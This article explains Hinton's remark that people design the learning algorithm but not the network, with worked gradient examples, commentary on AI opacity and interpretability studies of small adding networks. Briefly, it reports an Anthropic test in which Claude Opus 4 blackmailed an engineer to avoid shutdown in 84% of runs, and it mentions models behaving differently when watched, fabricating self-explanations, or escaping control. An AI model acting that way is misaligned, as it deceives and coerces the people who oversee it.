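# Geoffrey Hinton's "we designed the learning algorithm": why the makers of AI do not fully understand it

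## What Hinton said on 60 Minutes, and what a learning algorithm does

Geoffrey Hinton is a British computer scientist and cognitive psychologist whose work underlies most of what people now call artificial intelligence (AI). He studies neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection multiplies the signal it passes by a number called its weight. To build a modern network, people write a learning algorithm that adjusts the weights in response to data, rather than setting the weights by hand. Running this algorithm until the network performs well is called training.

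Hinton shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. On 8 October 2023, the CBS programme 60 Minutes broadcast an interview with him. One of his answers became a standard way of explaining why AI is a "black box". He was talking about systems whose workings anyone with access can inspect and still not understand, though people also use the phrase for systems whose owners keep the workings hidden.

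### The exchange and its wording

The full passage is in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023). The correspondent, Scott Pelley, asked whether AI systems learn better than the human mind, and Hinton thought they might. A little later, Hinton said, "We have a very good idea of sort of roughly what it's doing." But once things get really complicated, he said, people know no more about what is happening inside the system than about what is happening in a brain. Pelley objected that the system "was designed by people".

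"No, it wasn't," Hinton answers. He says people designed the learning algorithm, which he likens to "designing the principle of evolution". When that algorithm runs on data, it produces complex networks that perform tasks well, but "we don't really understand exactly how they do those things".

Retellings usually leave out Hinton's sentence about knowing roughly what the system is doing, which makes his answer sound bleaker. His comparison to the brain is also less bleak than it looks, because neuroscientists know a fair amount about brains. Hinton uses their findings about the early stages of vision when he explains neural networks.

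Several texts of the interview are in circulation. CBS's page carries a version updated for a rebroadcast, which 60 Minutes' *Agency in Crisis; The Godfather of AI; The Underboss* (2024) dates to 16 June 2024. The update changed the narration (Hinton's age, for instance, went from 75 to 76), but his answers in this passage match the older text. The blogger Stephen Downes reposted that text in *What was Gary Marcus thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, with his own comments and those of the psychologist Gary Marcus, a critic of Hinton who agreed with Hinton here.

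One set of captions for the original broadcast, 60 Minutes' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton*, drops the word "exactly" from the last sentence, almost certainly by mistake. Downes's copy and a machine transcript of the same broadcast, Coconote's *Exploring AI with Jeffrey Hinton*, both include the word. The captions also keep it in Pelley's question a few seconds earlier. Without it, Hinton would be contradicting his own statement, made about half a minute before, that people have a good rough idea.

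Hinton has used a similar qualifier when making the point elsewhere. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he says that people write a program specifying how the network learns, that the result is "not something that anybody programmed", and that "we don't exactly know" how it will work. On the podcast StarTalk (2026), a host suggested that programmers could put whatever biases they liked into the code. Hinton replied that the code people write only specifies how the network changes its connection strengths. Anyone can read and alter that code, but he described the strengths themselves as "a trillion real numbers and nobody quite knows how they work".

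Just before Hinton's "roughly" sentence, the programme includes a remark about a way of getting knowledge "that isn't fully understood". CBS News prints it without a speaker's name, as it prints Pelley's narration elsewhere, and the captions mark a change of speaker before and after it. In Downes's post, it directly follows Hinton's previous sentence, as if Hinton had said it. The words are very probably Pelley's. That leaves some doubt about what Hinton meant by "it" in "what it's doing", because viewers never hear the question he was answering. His comparison with a brain suggests he meant a working network, though he could have meant the learning process.

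Taken together, the answer contains four claims, and evidence could support or sink each of them separately:

- Nobody designed the network.
- People know roughly how it works.
- People do not know exactly how it works.
- The lack of design explains the lack of exact understanding.

Hinton never states the last of these outright. It comes from the order of the conversation, in which Pelley asks how people can fail to know exactly how the thing works if they designed it, and Hinton denies that they designed it. The link between designing a system and understanding it needs its own argument, because programmers lose track of large systems that they wrote line by line, and researchers have fully decoded a few small trained networks that nobody designed.

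### One weight, updated once

The smallest useful example is a network with one input, one output and one connection. The output is the input times the connection's weight. Suppose the weight starts at 0.5, the input is 2 and the desired output is 3. The network produces 0.5 × 2 = 1. The usual measure of error is the squared difference between the actual and desired outputs, here (1 − 3)² = 4.

To shrink the error, the learning algorithm needs to know how the error responds to a small change in the weight. Calculus supplies that number, the gradient:

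gradient = 2 × (output − target) × input = 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8

The minus sign means that raising the weight lowers the error. The algorithm then moves the weight in the direction that helps, by the gradient times a step size that people pick in advance. With a step size of 0.1:

new weight = 0.5 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.3

The output becomes 2.6 and the error falls from 4 to 0.16. The next two rounds bring the weight to 1.46 and then 1.492, closer each time to 1.5.

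People wrote the rule, picked the step size and supplied the example, but nobody chose the value 1.3. In that sense, Hinton's first claim holds even for a network with a single connection. His third claim doesn't, because anyone can see what this network does (it multiplies by about one and a half) and why its weight ended up where it did. So people can understand a weight that nobody designed, and something else must make a chatbot hard to understand.

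Part of it appears once there are two connections in a row. If a second connection, with a weight of 1, follows the first, the signal passes through a unit in the middle. For an input of 2, the middle unit produces the number 1, called its activation for that input, and the output is again 1. The algorithm now has two weights to adjust, and only the second affects the output directly.

Backpropagation deals with this. It starts at the output, where the error changes at a rate of 2 × (1 − 3) = −4 per unit of output. For the later weight, it multiplies −4 by the signal arriving there, which is 1, and gets a gradient of −4. For the earlier weight, it multiplies −4 by the later weight, which is also 1, and then by the input of 2, and gets a gradient of −8. Both gradients use the same −4, so it is calculated only once. In a network with many layers, the method works backwards one layer at a time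 and finds the gradient for every weight in one pass.

With the same step size, the weights move to 1.3 and 1.4, and the output goes to 3.64, which overshoots the target. The error is 0.41, much better than 4 but worse than the 0.16 from changing the earlier weight alone, because each gradient is calculated as if the other weight stayed fixed. This is one reason training takes many small steps. It also means that no weight has a right value on its own, since the effect of the earlier weight, now 1.3, depends on the later weight it is multiplied by.

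In the CBS interview, Hinton said the biggest chatbots have about a trillion connections, compared with roughly 100 trillion in a human brain. Reading a trillion connection weights aloud at one per second would take more than 31,000 years, and the full list would be a complete and accurate description of the network.

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) addresses that predicament. Lillicrap and Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students who take a course on the subject understand those lines. After training, researchers can inspect every weight and every elementary operation, but they still cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the numbers. The paper also qualifies the comparison Hinton later made with the brain. Researchers may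 understand an artificial network as poorly as they understand a brain, but they have all the information about the network and can run any experiment they like on it, which no neuroscientist can do with a person.

### A bird detector built by hand

To show what a designed network would look like, Hinton likes to describe a system for deciding whether a picture shows a bird, and he went through it at length on StarTalk. To a computer, a greyscale picture is an array of brightness values, one for each pixel. A single pixel's brightness is no use as evidence of a bird, since birds can be black or white, near or far, and so can other things.

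So the first layer finds edges. Hinton takes two side-by-side columns of three pixels each and connects all six pixels to one unit, with large positive weights on the left column and large negative weights on the right. The contributions cancel to zero when the columns are equally bright, but add up to a large total when the left is bright and the right is dark. For example, with weights of +1 and −1 and brightnesses of 0.9 and 0.1, the total is 2.7 − 0.3 = 2.4. A large total marks an edge at that spot, with the brighter side on the left. Covering a whole picture takes such units at thousands of positions, dozens of orientations and several scales.

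One unit in the next layer responds to edges that slope towards each other and meet in a point, which might be a beak. Another responds to edges arranged in a rough ring, which might be an eye or a button. A unit in the third layer responds to a possible beak and a possible eye in the right relative positions, which might be a head. The final "bird" unit takes its input from the units for heads, feet and wing tips.

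The builder of this network could give a reason for every weight. One is negative, for example, because the right-hand column ought to be dark. People understand a bridge or a clock in this way, and Pelley's objection rested on the assumption that the makers of AI understand it in the same way. Hinton's problem with setting the weights by hand is the amount of work. A decent detector might need a billion connections, and the features would have to work for cats and politicians as well as birds. By his account, people tried for about half a century to write programs that could do the job and never really succeeded.

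Instead, he starts the network with random weights and lets backpropagation find better ones. The hand-built version shouldn't be taken as a description of what training produces. When Yascha Mounk objected, in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, that this still sounded like somebody feeding rules into a machine, Hinton explained that he was describing the sort of thing one would want learning to end up with. On StarTalk he admitted that he had simply made up the step from beak to head, and said there might be much better features to look for. One has to examine a trained network to find out whether it contains beak detectors.

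### Where the comparison with evolution works

Hinton told Pelley that designing a learning algorithm is a bit like designing the principle of evolution. The analogy is a fair illustration of how a short rule can produce something intricate. Variation and selection can be explained in a few sentences, while explaining an eye that evolved through them takes a textbook. The update rule above fits on one line, and repeating it over a great deal of data produces a chatbot.

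It's misleading as a picture of how the rule operates, and the best source for the objection is Hinton. He explained it to Martin Ford in *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), using what he called a "dumb mutation algorithm". The algorithm changes one weight slightly, runs a set of examples, and keeps the change if the network does better. It then moves on to the next weight, and goes through all of them many times. This would eventually work. Speaking to Mounk, Hinton called it "a kind of evolutionary learning algorithm" and reckoned that it would need billions of years to get good at recognising birds.

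Hinton told Ford that evolution has to work by trial and error because the path from genes to a finished animal runs through an environment that nobody can predict. The only way to learn the effect of a mutation is to let the animal live and see. In a neural network, the whole path from input to output is inside the program, and every weight on it is known. Backpropagation can therefore compute the effect of a small change to each weight, for all the weights at once, without trying the changes out. Hinton said this speeds up learning by a factor equal to the number of weights, so a network with a billion weights learns a billion times faster.

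The 60 Minutes narration describes a message going back through the layers to indicate whether a pathway was right or wrong, and concludes that the machine teaches itself "by trial and error". That description fits the mutation algorithm better than backpropagation, which gives the direction and size of the change for each weight.

Engineers have a kind of control over their networks that no breeder has over a population, because they can calculate how a small change to any weight would affect the error on any example. A gradient of −8 means that raising the weight slightly would reduce the error on that example, but it doesn't show what the weight is for or whether it has anything to do with beaks. Training needs only the gradients, a trillion at a time, so a network can become very good at something without anyone having to work out how it does it.

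There is another mismatch. Evolution has no target, and training has one that somebody picked.

### What else people choose

That last difference suggests that "we designed the learning algorithm" understates what people do. In the one-weight example, they also decided that there should be a single connection, that the right answer to 2 was 3, and that the squared error should be reduced. For a real system, these decisions become the architecture (how many units, in what layers, connected how), the data and the training goal. Lillicrap and Kording observe that the papers announcing well-known image-recognition and Go-playing networks set out the architecture, the formula for the error, the learning rule and the source of the data. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), a review of image-recognition networks, describes a similar way of summarizing a network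 by its architecture, training goal and learning algorithm, with the particular computations treated as emerging from these three. The review also mentions experiments with random weights, which help to show how much the architecture contributes by itself.

Hinton knows this. In the Nobel Prize interview he said that people control these systems mainly through the behaviour they show them in training, and he complained that companies train chatbots on everything they can get, including the diaries of serial killers. On StarTalk he described a further stage, in which people rate a chatbot's answers and more training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. Choices like these affect a system's behaviour a good deal, so a company that made them badly could not excuse itself by saying that nobody designed the network.

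The first claim therefore holds in a narrower but still substantial form: people design the conditions under which a network forms, but not the mechanism that results. Data is the awkward case among these conditions, because choosing it is very different from knowing what it contains. The architecture, goal and learning rule all fit into a few equations. Lillicrap and Kording argue that the data cannot be compressed that way, because the world it records is full of facts that follow from no general principle. Their example is balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, which children and clowns tend to hold, and which are red in a famous song. To cope with the world, a network has to learn a huge number of such facts, which it stores spread across its weights.

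Hinton's fourth claim depends on this argument. A designer works from a plan short enough for a person to hold in mind, and that plan also explains how the result works. A trained network is made without such a plan and gets most of its content from the data, so there may be no short explanation of how it works. Lillicrap and Kording offered this as a reason to expect difficulty but didn't claim to have proved it. They allowed that someone might yet find an intermediate language for describing how a trained network works, and noted that programmers could then use it to write such networks directly instead of training them.

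## Public statements: who repeated the claim and who denied it

Hinton had made both halves of the argument years before the 60 Minutes interview, and he didn't sound worried then. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, quotes a 2018 lecture in which Hinton said that a system for handling language works much better if it starts with no linguistic knowledge. It ends up with lots of that knowledge, he added, "but it wasn't put in by people." Wright, a journalist, had assumed in 1983, like most people in AI, that somebody would have to explain the meanings of words to a machine, but this turned out to be unnecessary.

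Hinton used the other half of the claim, the lack of exact understanding, to argue against regulation. In December 2018 he told Wired that regulators shouldn't insist on explanations from AI systems, since people can't explain how they do things either. In 2020 he made the point on Twitter by describing a cancer patient who must choose between a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate and a "black box" AI surgeon that can't explain how it works but has a 90% cure rate. He asked whether the AI surgeon should be illegal.

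These arguments start from the premise he later put to Pelley, that nobody can say exactly how a network does what it does. In 2020 he combined it with the idea that patients can judge a surgeon by results. In 2023 he combined it with the worries that AI systems may become more intelligent than people and might escape control by writing code to modify themselves. He could move from reassurance to alarm without changing his mind about the premise. The important question is whether a good record is a safe guide to what a system will do next. A surgeon's record usually is, because new patients are much like earlier ones.

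The 2018 remark started a separate argument about whether anyone needs the explanations. Data Science Central's *Why I agree with Geoff Hinton* notes that a range of experts had explained why Hinton was wrong, but sides with him. The post blames the media and an industry that profits from scaring people about unexplainable AI, and points out that most Western countries already have laws against discrimination. Such laws can be used against a lender whose results show bias, but they are less help to a rejected applicant who wants to know what to change.

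### Agreement from critics, laboratories and a quiz

Opinions show what informed people believe, though they can't settle whether anybody understands a network, and agreement counts for more when it comes from a critic. In the notes on the 60 Minutes interview that Downes reposted, Gary Marcus denied that chatbots are intelligent, that they understand what they write, and that their connections can sensibly be compared with the brain's. Yet beside the answer about the learning algorithm he wrote "Fully agree with Geoff here." He called the makers' incomplete understanding a serious problem because it makes chatbots hard to debug and because nobody can predict their answers the way they can predict a calculator's. Downes replied that the same is true of human learners, which is why teachers test them repeatedly. Hinton had made a similar argument in 2018.

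Reprints like these and Hinton's own later statements add no independent source for the claim. Most later restatements use a different image, that people grow these systems instead of building them. The best-known version comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he writes that when an AI system summarises a financial document, nobody knows "at a specific or precise level" why it chooses one word over another. He credits his co-founder Chris Olah with saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". In a footnote, he compares developers to gardeners, who pick the species, the water, the sunlight and the trellis but can't predict a plant's exact shape.

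Amodei also calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". That is too strong, because doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. He doesn't expect the ignorance to last, and bets that within five to ten years interpretability (research into what trained networks compute and how) will provide something like an MRI scanner for AI.

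Amodei has interests here, and he is open about them in the essay. He argues for export controls on chips to China and says that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage. One of his examples bears on Hinton's old quarrel with regulators. Where the law requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions, they can't use a model that nobody can explain. But Amodei thinks it is too early for governments to make companies inspect the insides of their models, because it isn't clear what such a law should require.

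Other researchers have also compared developing AI to growing something. Josh Batson, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, did so on a Lawfare podcast, where he also used the comparison of a horse that stops for no reason its rider can discover. In September 2026 Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at the research group Redwood Research, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that developers can't design specific behaviours as they can in ordinary software, and that "you're sort of growing it". None of them uses Hinton's wording, but their statements aren't fully independent, since Batson, Olah and Amodei are colleagues and people readily repeat a useful image.

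Axios reports that every leading laboratory now has a team trying to find out what its own AI is doing. These teams are better evidence than the quotations, because the companies are paying for them. The same article quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as writing that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". His statement is easy to confuse with Hinton's, which is about how AI works rather than its consequences. Many mechanics in 1908 could explain the Model T's engine even though nobody understood the consequences of the car.

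Much of The New York Times' *We Don’t Really Know How A.I. Works. That’s a Problem* is about why asking a chatbot to explain itself is not enough. Research from Apple and Arizona State University found that models often explain themselves inconsistently or make explanations up. A medical model that works on biological data cannot explain itself in words, and if a language model explains it instead, somebody has to check that explanation. Been Kim, who leads an interpretability team at Google, argues that even a familiar word may stand for something different inside a language model. If so, "white blood cells" in the explanation might not mean what a doctor means by the phrase. SignalFire's *If we don’t understand AI, how can we build it?* (2026), a post on a venture capital firm's blog, cites the same article's report that a research lead at Google DeepMind had grown disillusioned with a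 popular interpretability technique after a year of focused work on it. That work makes his testimony worth more than a general confession of ignorance.

By November 2026 the claim had appeared in a quiz at a university "AI Day", which Henry (2026) describes in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*. The physicist Barak Shoshany asked which groups fully understand how modern AIs work, and the options included mathematicians, employees of the big laboratories, and Hinton and Yoshua Bengio by name. He answered that "AIs are black boxes" and no one fully understands them. He also notes in his slides that testing can't guarantee that a system has acquired the goals its makers wanted, particularly if it recognises a test and behaves differently while people are watching. The same objection applies to Hinton's surgeon analogy, because a cure rate is reassuring only if the surgeon operates the same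 way when nobody is counting.

Henry had come to give a talk arguing that AI is *not* a black box, but he stayed quiet because the question included the word "fully", and the honest answer was no. That word makes the claim easier to defend but less informative. Henry points out that biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what it does and why. Hinton's "exactly" and Amodei's "specific or precise" have a similar effect. All three statements allow for a great deal of partial knowledge without indicating how much there is.

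A company that admits it doesn't understand its product is in one way speaking against its own interest, since customers in medicine or banking want reliability, but mystery can also help sell the product. Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, argues that without some awe around it, a technology its makers can't control is just a shoddy system. *When the “Black Box Problem” Becomes the Default Message* makes a related complaint, that companies can say their systems are unknowable whenever they would rather not answer a question with evidence. These motives don't make the admissions false, but they do mean that counting the admissions isn't enough to settle whether the claim is true.

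### The claim that the problem was "resolved"

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz flatly denied the claim in a statement about AI to the US President, and it later gave similar advice to the UK Parliament. Both times, the firm acknowledged the worry that AI models are black boxes whose logic nobody can follow, but said that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes the passage and notes that the firm didn't specify the advancements. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, signed the statement to the President, as did the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and about a dozen others.

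Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models* shows why the firm cared whether the black-box problem had been solved. The firm submitted it to a House of Lords committee studying large language models, the neural networks trained to predict text that chatbots run on. The firm argued that academic researchers depend on open-source models, which anyone can download, and that overbearing regulation risked handing the West's technological lead to China. If researchers had solved the black-box problem, lawmakers would have had one less reason to restrict such models. The disputed sentence goes on to say that the advances ensured "the integrity of open-source code models".

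People can inspect an open-source model they have downloaded, but IBM's *What is black box AI?* points out that even users of these models can't interpret what happens inside each layer while the model runs.

Neel Nanda, who runs a Google DeepMind team that looks for the step-by-step mechanisms inside trained networks, said almost any machine-learning researcher should have known that the firm's statement was false. He added that the statement was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was quite accurate to say "we don't understand how neural networks work". Researchers like Nanda and Gao would have made the advances, or at least heard about them.

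Some of the claim's backers later abandoned it. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the statement he had signed and called it "clearly incorrect", adding, "but I don't care much about that issue". Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, had made the same claim at a bipartisan forum in the US Senate. When pressed, he acknowledged that it wasn't true. According to If Anyone Builds It, nobody is known to have corrected the record with either government.

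The website is not a neutral source, because it accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Carmack's and Casado's admissions are still credible, because they went against their own side.

Milder denials have held up better. Wright reports LeCun's argument that researchers understand their models well enough for humanity not to worry about large, dark surprises. Wright replies that recent history is full of surprises, such as the ability to write computer code, which emerged as a by-product of training before engineers worked to improve it. This is a fair reply about whether researchers can predict new abilities, but it doesn't show that people couldn't explain the ability once they knew about it.

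Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* reports that Barzilay, a deep-learning researcher who works on predicting breast cancer from mammograms, calls the black-box problem "a myth", partly because there are many methods for interpreting a system's results. How much those methods explain has to be checked case by case. Barzilay's position is at least compatible with Hinton's remark that we know "roughly" what the system is doing.

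### The model that "taught itself" Bengali

In April 2023, six months before it broadcast the Hinton interview, 60 Minutes overstated how mysterious AI systems are. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, spoke on the programme of a "black box", an aspect of these systems that people in the field don't fully understand. The programme also claimed that a Google model had taught itself Bengali without having been trained on it. Researchers soon pointed out that its training data included Bengali.

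No engineer wrote rules of Bengali grammar into the model, but it learned them from text that people had put in its training data. The story had wrongly presented the ability as coming from nowhere. Checking the training data was enough to correct this mistake, which had nothing to do with the difficulty of reading a network's weights.

### The objection that people do know how these systems work

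Salvaggio raises a more serious objection: "We know how LLMs work." Large language models, Salvaggio writes, associate words in a vast mathematical space, and one can trace which words are likely to go together. The objection has some merit, since anyone who has the weights can check every step of the arithmetic.

Salvaggio's main example is a test that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4. The testers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails showing that an engineer planned to shut it down and implying that he was cheating on his spouse. The model was left with two options, blackmail or accepting the shutdown, and it produced blackmail 84% of the time. Salvaggio does not find this mysterious, because he thinks the testers had written a dramatic scenario and the model followed the statistical patterns that the prompt called up.

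The explanation that the model was following statistical patterns shaped by the prompt may well be right as a rough account, and it's a useful corrective to headlines about a scheming machine. But it would have fitted almost any result, including one in which the model threatened the engineer in only 10% of the runs. To explain the 84%, somebody would have to identify what in the network led to a threat in most runs but not in the others, and what change to the emails would have made threats the minority. Hinton means this kind of knowledge when he says that people don't know exactly how networks do things.

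Salvaggio concedes more than the title of the piece suggests, saying that Amodei's admission is accurate in context and that the opaque part is how the model infers specific correlations from its training data. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* uses a distinction from Anders Søgaard that helps locate the remaining disagreement. A system has *training opacity* when experts can't say, on inspection, how its weights came from its data. One cause is that learning algorithms are highly sensitive to tiny changes in the data, including the order of the examples. A system has *inference opacity* when experts can't say why a given input leads to a given output, which the paper attributes to the large number of weights. Salvaggio's concession is mostly about training, while Hinton's complaint that people don't know how networks "do those things" is about inference as well.

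SignalFire's post argues that the two camps can both be right, for much the reason Lillicrap and Kording gave: knowing the building blocks isn't the same as knowing what the network has learned. It cites the physicist P. W. Anderson, who argued in 1972 that being able to reduce everything to simple laws doesn't mean being able to reconstruct the universe from them. If Anyone Builds It uses the example of a car's differential, which lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds in a bend. Someone who asks how it works wants to know about the gears, and a lecture on quantum fields wouldn't explain them, even if everything in it were true.

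Salvaggio is most persuasive on the other meaning of "black box", a system whose owners keep its workings hidden. Companies decide whether to publish their training data, their criteria for choosing it, and the system prompt, which is the set of instructions a chatbot receives before the user types anything. Elon Musk had promised that the chatbot Grok would be a "maximum truth-seeking AI". Salvaggio describes it as a standard language model whose distinctive brand came from a line of plain English in a hidden prompt. When outsiders don't know which rules a chatbot is following, Salvaggio writes, "That's not a black box. It's just a policy decision." Salvaggio also says that earlier campaigners against black boxes in banking wanted to see the data and the decision process behind loan approvals, and had little interest in the internal mathematics of neural networks.

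One can often tell the two meanings apart by asking whether a question would be answered if the company published everything it has. Publication would show whether a model saw Bengali in training and what Grok's instructions were. It would not explain the 84%, at least not straight away, because Anthropic already has the weights, the prompt and the records of the test. Henry uses "black box" only for cases in which people can't look inside, and so denies that the phrase applies to a model whose weights they hold. This is a disagreement about a label, since Henry accepts that nobody yet fully understands what the weights do.

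People can inspect every operation in today's AI, but they can do the same with software they understand, so inspection alone can't be enough for understanding. *If Anyone Builds It* compares today's AI with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue also contained numbers and produced many more when it ran. Its engineers could have said what each number meant and predicted with some confidence how changing it would alter the program's play. They wouldn't have included a part without knowing what it did. The writers judge that all interpretability research so far has achieved less than a thousandth of that understanding, though they say they didn't calculate the figure.

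The comparison also shows that understanding a system is different from predicting what it will do. Deep Blue's engineers couldn't have predicted its moves against Kasparov without running the program, or they could have beaten him themselves. But they could trace a surprising move afterwards through numbers that stood for things a chess player would recognise, such as king safety.

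## Experiments on small networks: what was designed and what was learned

Researchers have traced how a trained network reached its answers, much as Deep Blue's engineers could trace a chess move, although this network was tiny and did nothing but add. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add modulo 113. That means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, much as four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. Neel Nanda, who later called the Andreessen Horowitz statement false, did most of the investigation.

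People made these decisions about the network:

- The architecture was a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the design behind chatbots. It turns each input into a list of 128 numbers, combines the inputs using four "attention heads", and passes the result through a layer of 512 units. That comes to about 227,000 weights.
- The data consisted of 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, with the right answers.
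- The goal was to give the right answer a much higher score than the other 112. The measure of how far the network falls short of this is called the loss.
- The learning algorithm was a standard descendant of the update rule described earlier, with a step size of 0.001. It ran through the data 40,000 times and also shrank every weight slightly at each step, which is called weight decay.

Nothing on the list involves angles or circles. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so its input didn't even include the fact that 61 comes after 60. After training, it also correctly answered nearly all the sums it hadn't been trained on.

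### How the network adds 60 and 70

When Nanda and colleagues varied the inputs from 0 to 112, the numbers inside the network rose and fell in regular waves. Only five frequencies mattered much: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

A frequency of 14 means the network places the numbers around a circle, each one 14/113 of a full turn (about 44.6°) beyond the last. This puts 60 at 156.1° and 70 at 242.1°. The angles add up to 398.2°, which is 38.2° past a full turn, and the number at 38.2° is 17. That is the right answer, since 60 + 70 = 130 and 130 − 113 = 17. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113, because 113 steps around the circle lead back to the start.

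The network doesn't handle the angles directly. It represents each one by its cosine and sine, multiplies these together, and combines the products according to an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

A similar identity gives the sine. The last step compares the result with every candidate answer c. For a frequency k, the score is

score(c) = cos(2πk(60 + 70 − c)/113)

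When c is 17, the bracket equals 113, the angle is a whole number of turns, and the cosine reaches its maximum of 1. But one frequency doesn't separate the candidates well. On the circle for k = 14, the numbers 9 and 25 are only about 3° from 17, and both score 0.998. On the circle for k = 35, they are almost opposite 17 and score −0.990, so adding the two scores rules them out. The sum doesn't rule out 1 or 33, which score high on both circles but lower on others.

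| Candidate answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 9 or 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 1 or 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

If the frequencies are weighted equally, 1 and 33 have the next-highest totals, which are barely half the highest. The network weights some frequencies more than others, which changes the totals but not which number has the highest one.

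### Testing the explanation by altering the network

The waves might have been a by-product of some other method, so Nanda and colleagues altered the network to check. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output made the loss much worse. Removing everything except the five improved it by 70%, which suggests that the rest was leftover noise. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 units with values calculated from formulas made of sines and cosines. The loss rose by 3% and the accuracy didn't change.

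Four more networks, trained the same way from different random starting weights, used the same method with different sets of three or four frequencies. So people chose neither the method nor the frequencies 14 and 35. Yet anyone who follows the table can say why the network answers 17 and not 9, and which part to remove to make it fail. People can understand a network that nobody designed, so Hinton's fourth claim, that the lack of design explains the lack of understanding, can't hold as a general rule.

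The paper described the algorithm as "fully" reverse engineered, which was a slight overstatement. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, pointed out that the earlier paper described what went into the layer of 512 units and what came out, but not how the units turned one into the other. Lawrence Chan worked on both papers. The later one also supplies the missing step for a closely related network. Each unit contributes something like a thin rectangle under a curve, and the total area of the rectangles is close to the cosine that the network needs.

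### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives reason to doubt that someone could work out a network's method from the list of human decisions alone. The researchers trained networks to add modulo 59 and varied how freely the attention heads could operate. With ordinary attention, the networks seemed to add angles as Nanda's had, a method the paper calls the clock. When the researchers fixed the attention so that it treated both inputs alike, the networks learned a different method.

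This algorithm, called the pizza, also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between the two inputs. On an ordinary clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 5 and the point halfway between 2 and 4 both lie on the line from 3 to 9, and both pairs add up to 6. Every sum has its own line through the centre, so the network only has to find which line the halfway point is on, like picking a slice. That takes no multiplication, which suits a network with restricted attention.

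The method fails when the inputs are opposite each other on the clock face. The halfway point between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the halfway point between 2 and 8, though the two sums differ. The networks got round this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues left one network with a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%.

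Only about 34% of the one-layer networks that scored perfectly on sums held back for testing arranged the numbers in clean circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the paper left for later study. So the code, the data and a perfect test score would not have been enough to determine how a given network added. They would have helped somewhat in predicting it, since weaker attention made the pizza algorithm more likely and wider layers shifted the point at which the clock algorithm took over.

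McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), that the two methods are both versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it has to be 10. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and only the right answer scores well at every frequency. In the table above, k = 14 leaves 9, 17 and 25 as candidates, and k = 35 eliminates two of them.

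In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each kind, and found nearly the same arrangement of inputs inside both. After comparing hundreds of other networks, they concluded that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, "does not occur naturally in practice". If they are right, the change in attention mattered less than it first seemed, and the method a network learns is easier to predict from the training procedure. It also means that specialists spent more than two years revising their account of networks that only do addition. McCracken and colleagues still list open questions, such as why an extra layer sharply cuts the number of frequencies a network uses.

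The most direct attempt to explain what a network learns from how it is trained is *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They studied an even simpler network, without attention, and proved that frequencies compete within each unit during training. The frequency that wins is the one that starts out strongest and best aligned between the unit's incoming and outgoing weights, so each unit's final frequency can largely be predicted from the random starting weights. However, their proof starts by describing the weights as waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that such analyses presuppose that waves are the right description, and tries to derive the waves from the training data instead.

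### Training a network to be readable

All this work took the learning algorithm as given and tried to decipher the result. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the training instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on computer code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each unit then has just a few connections, so it can't easily serve dozens of unrelated functions.

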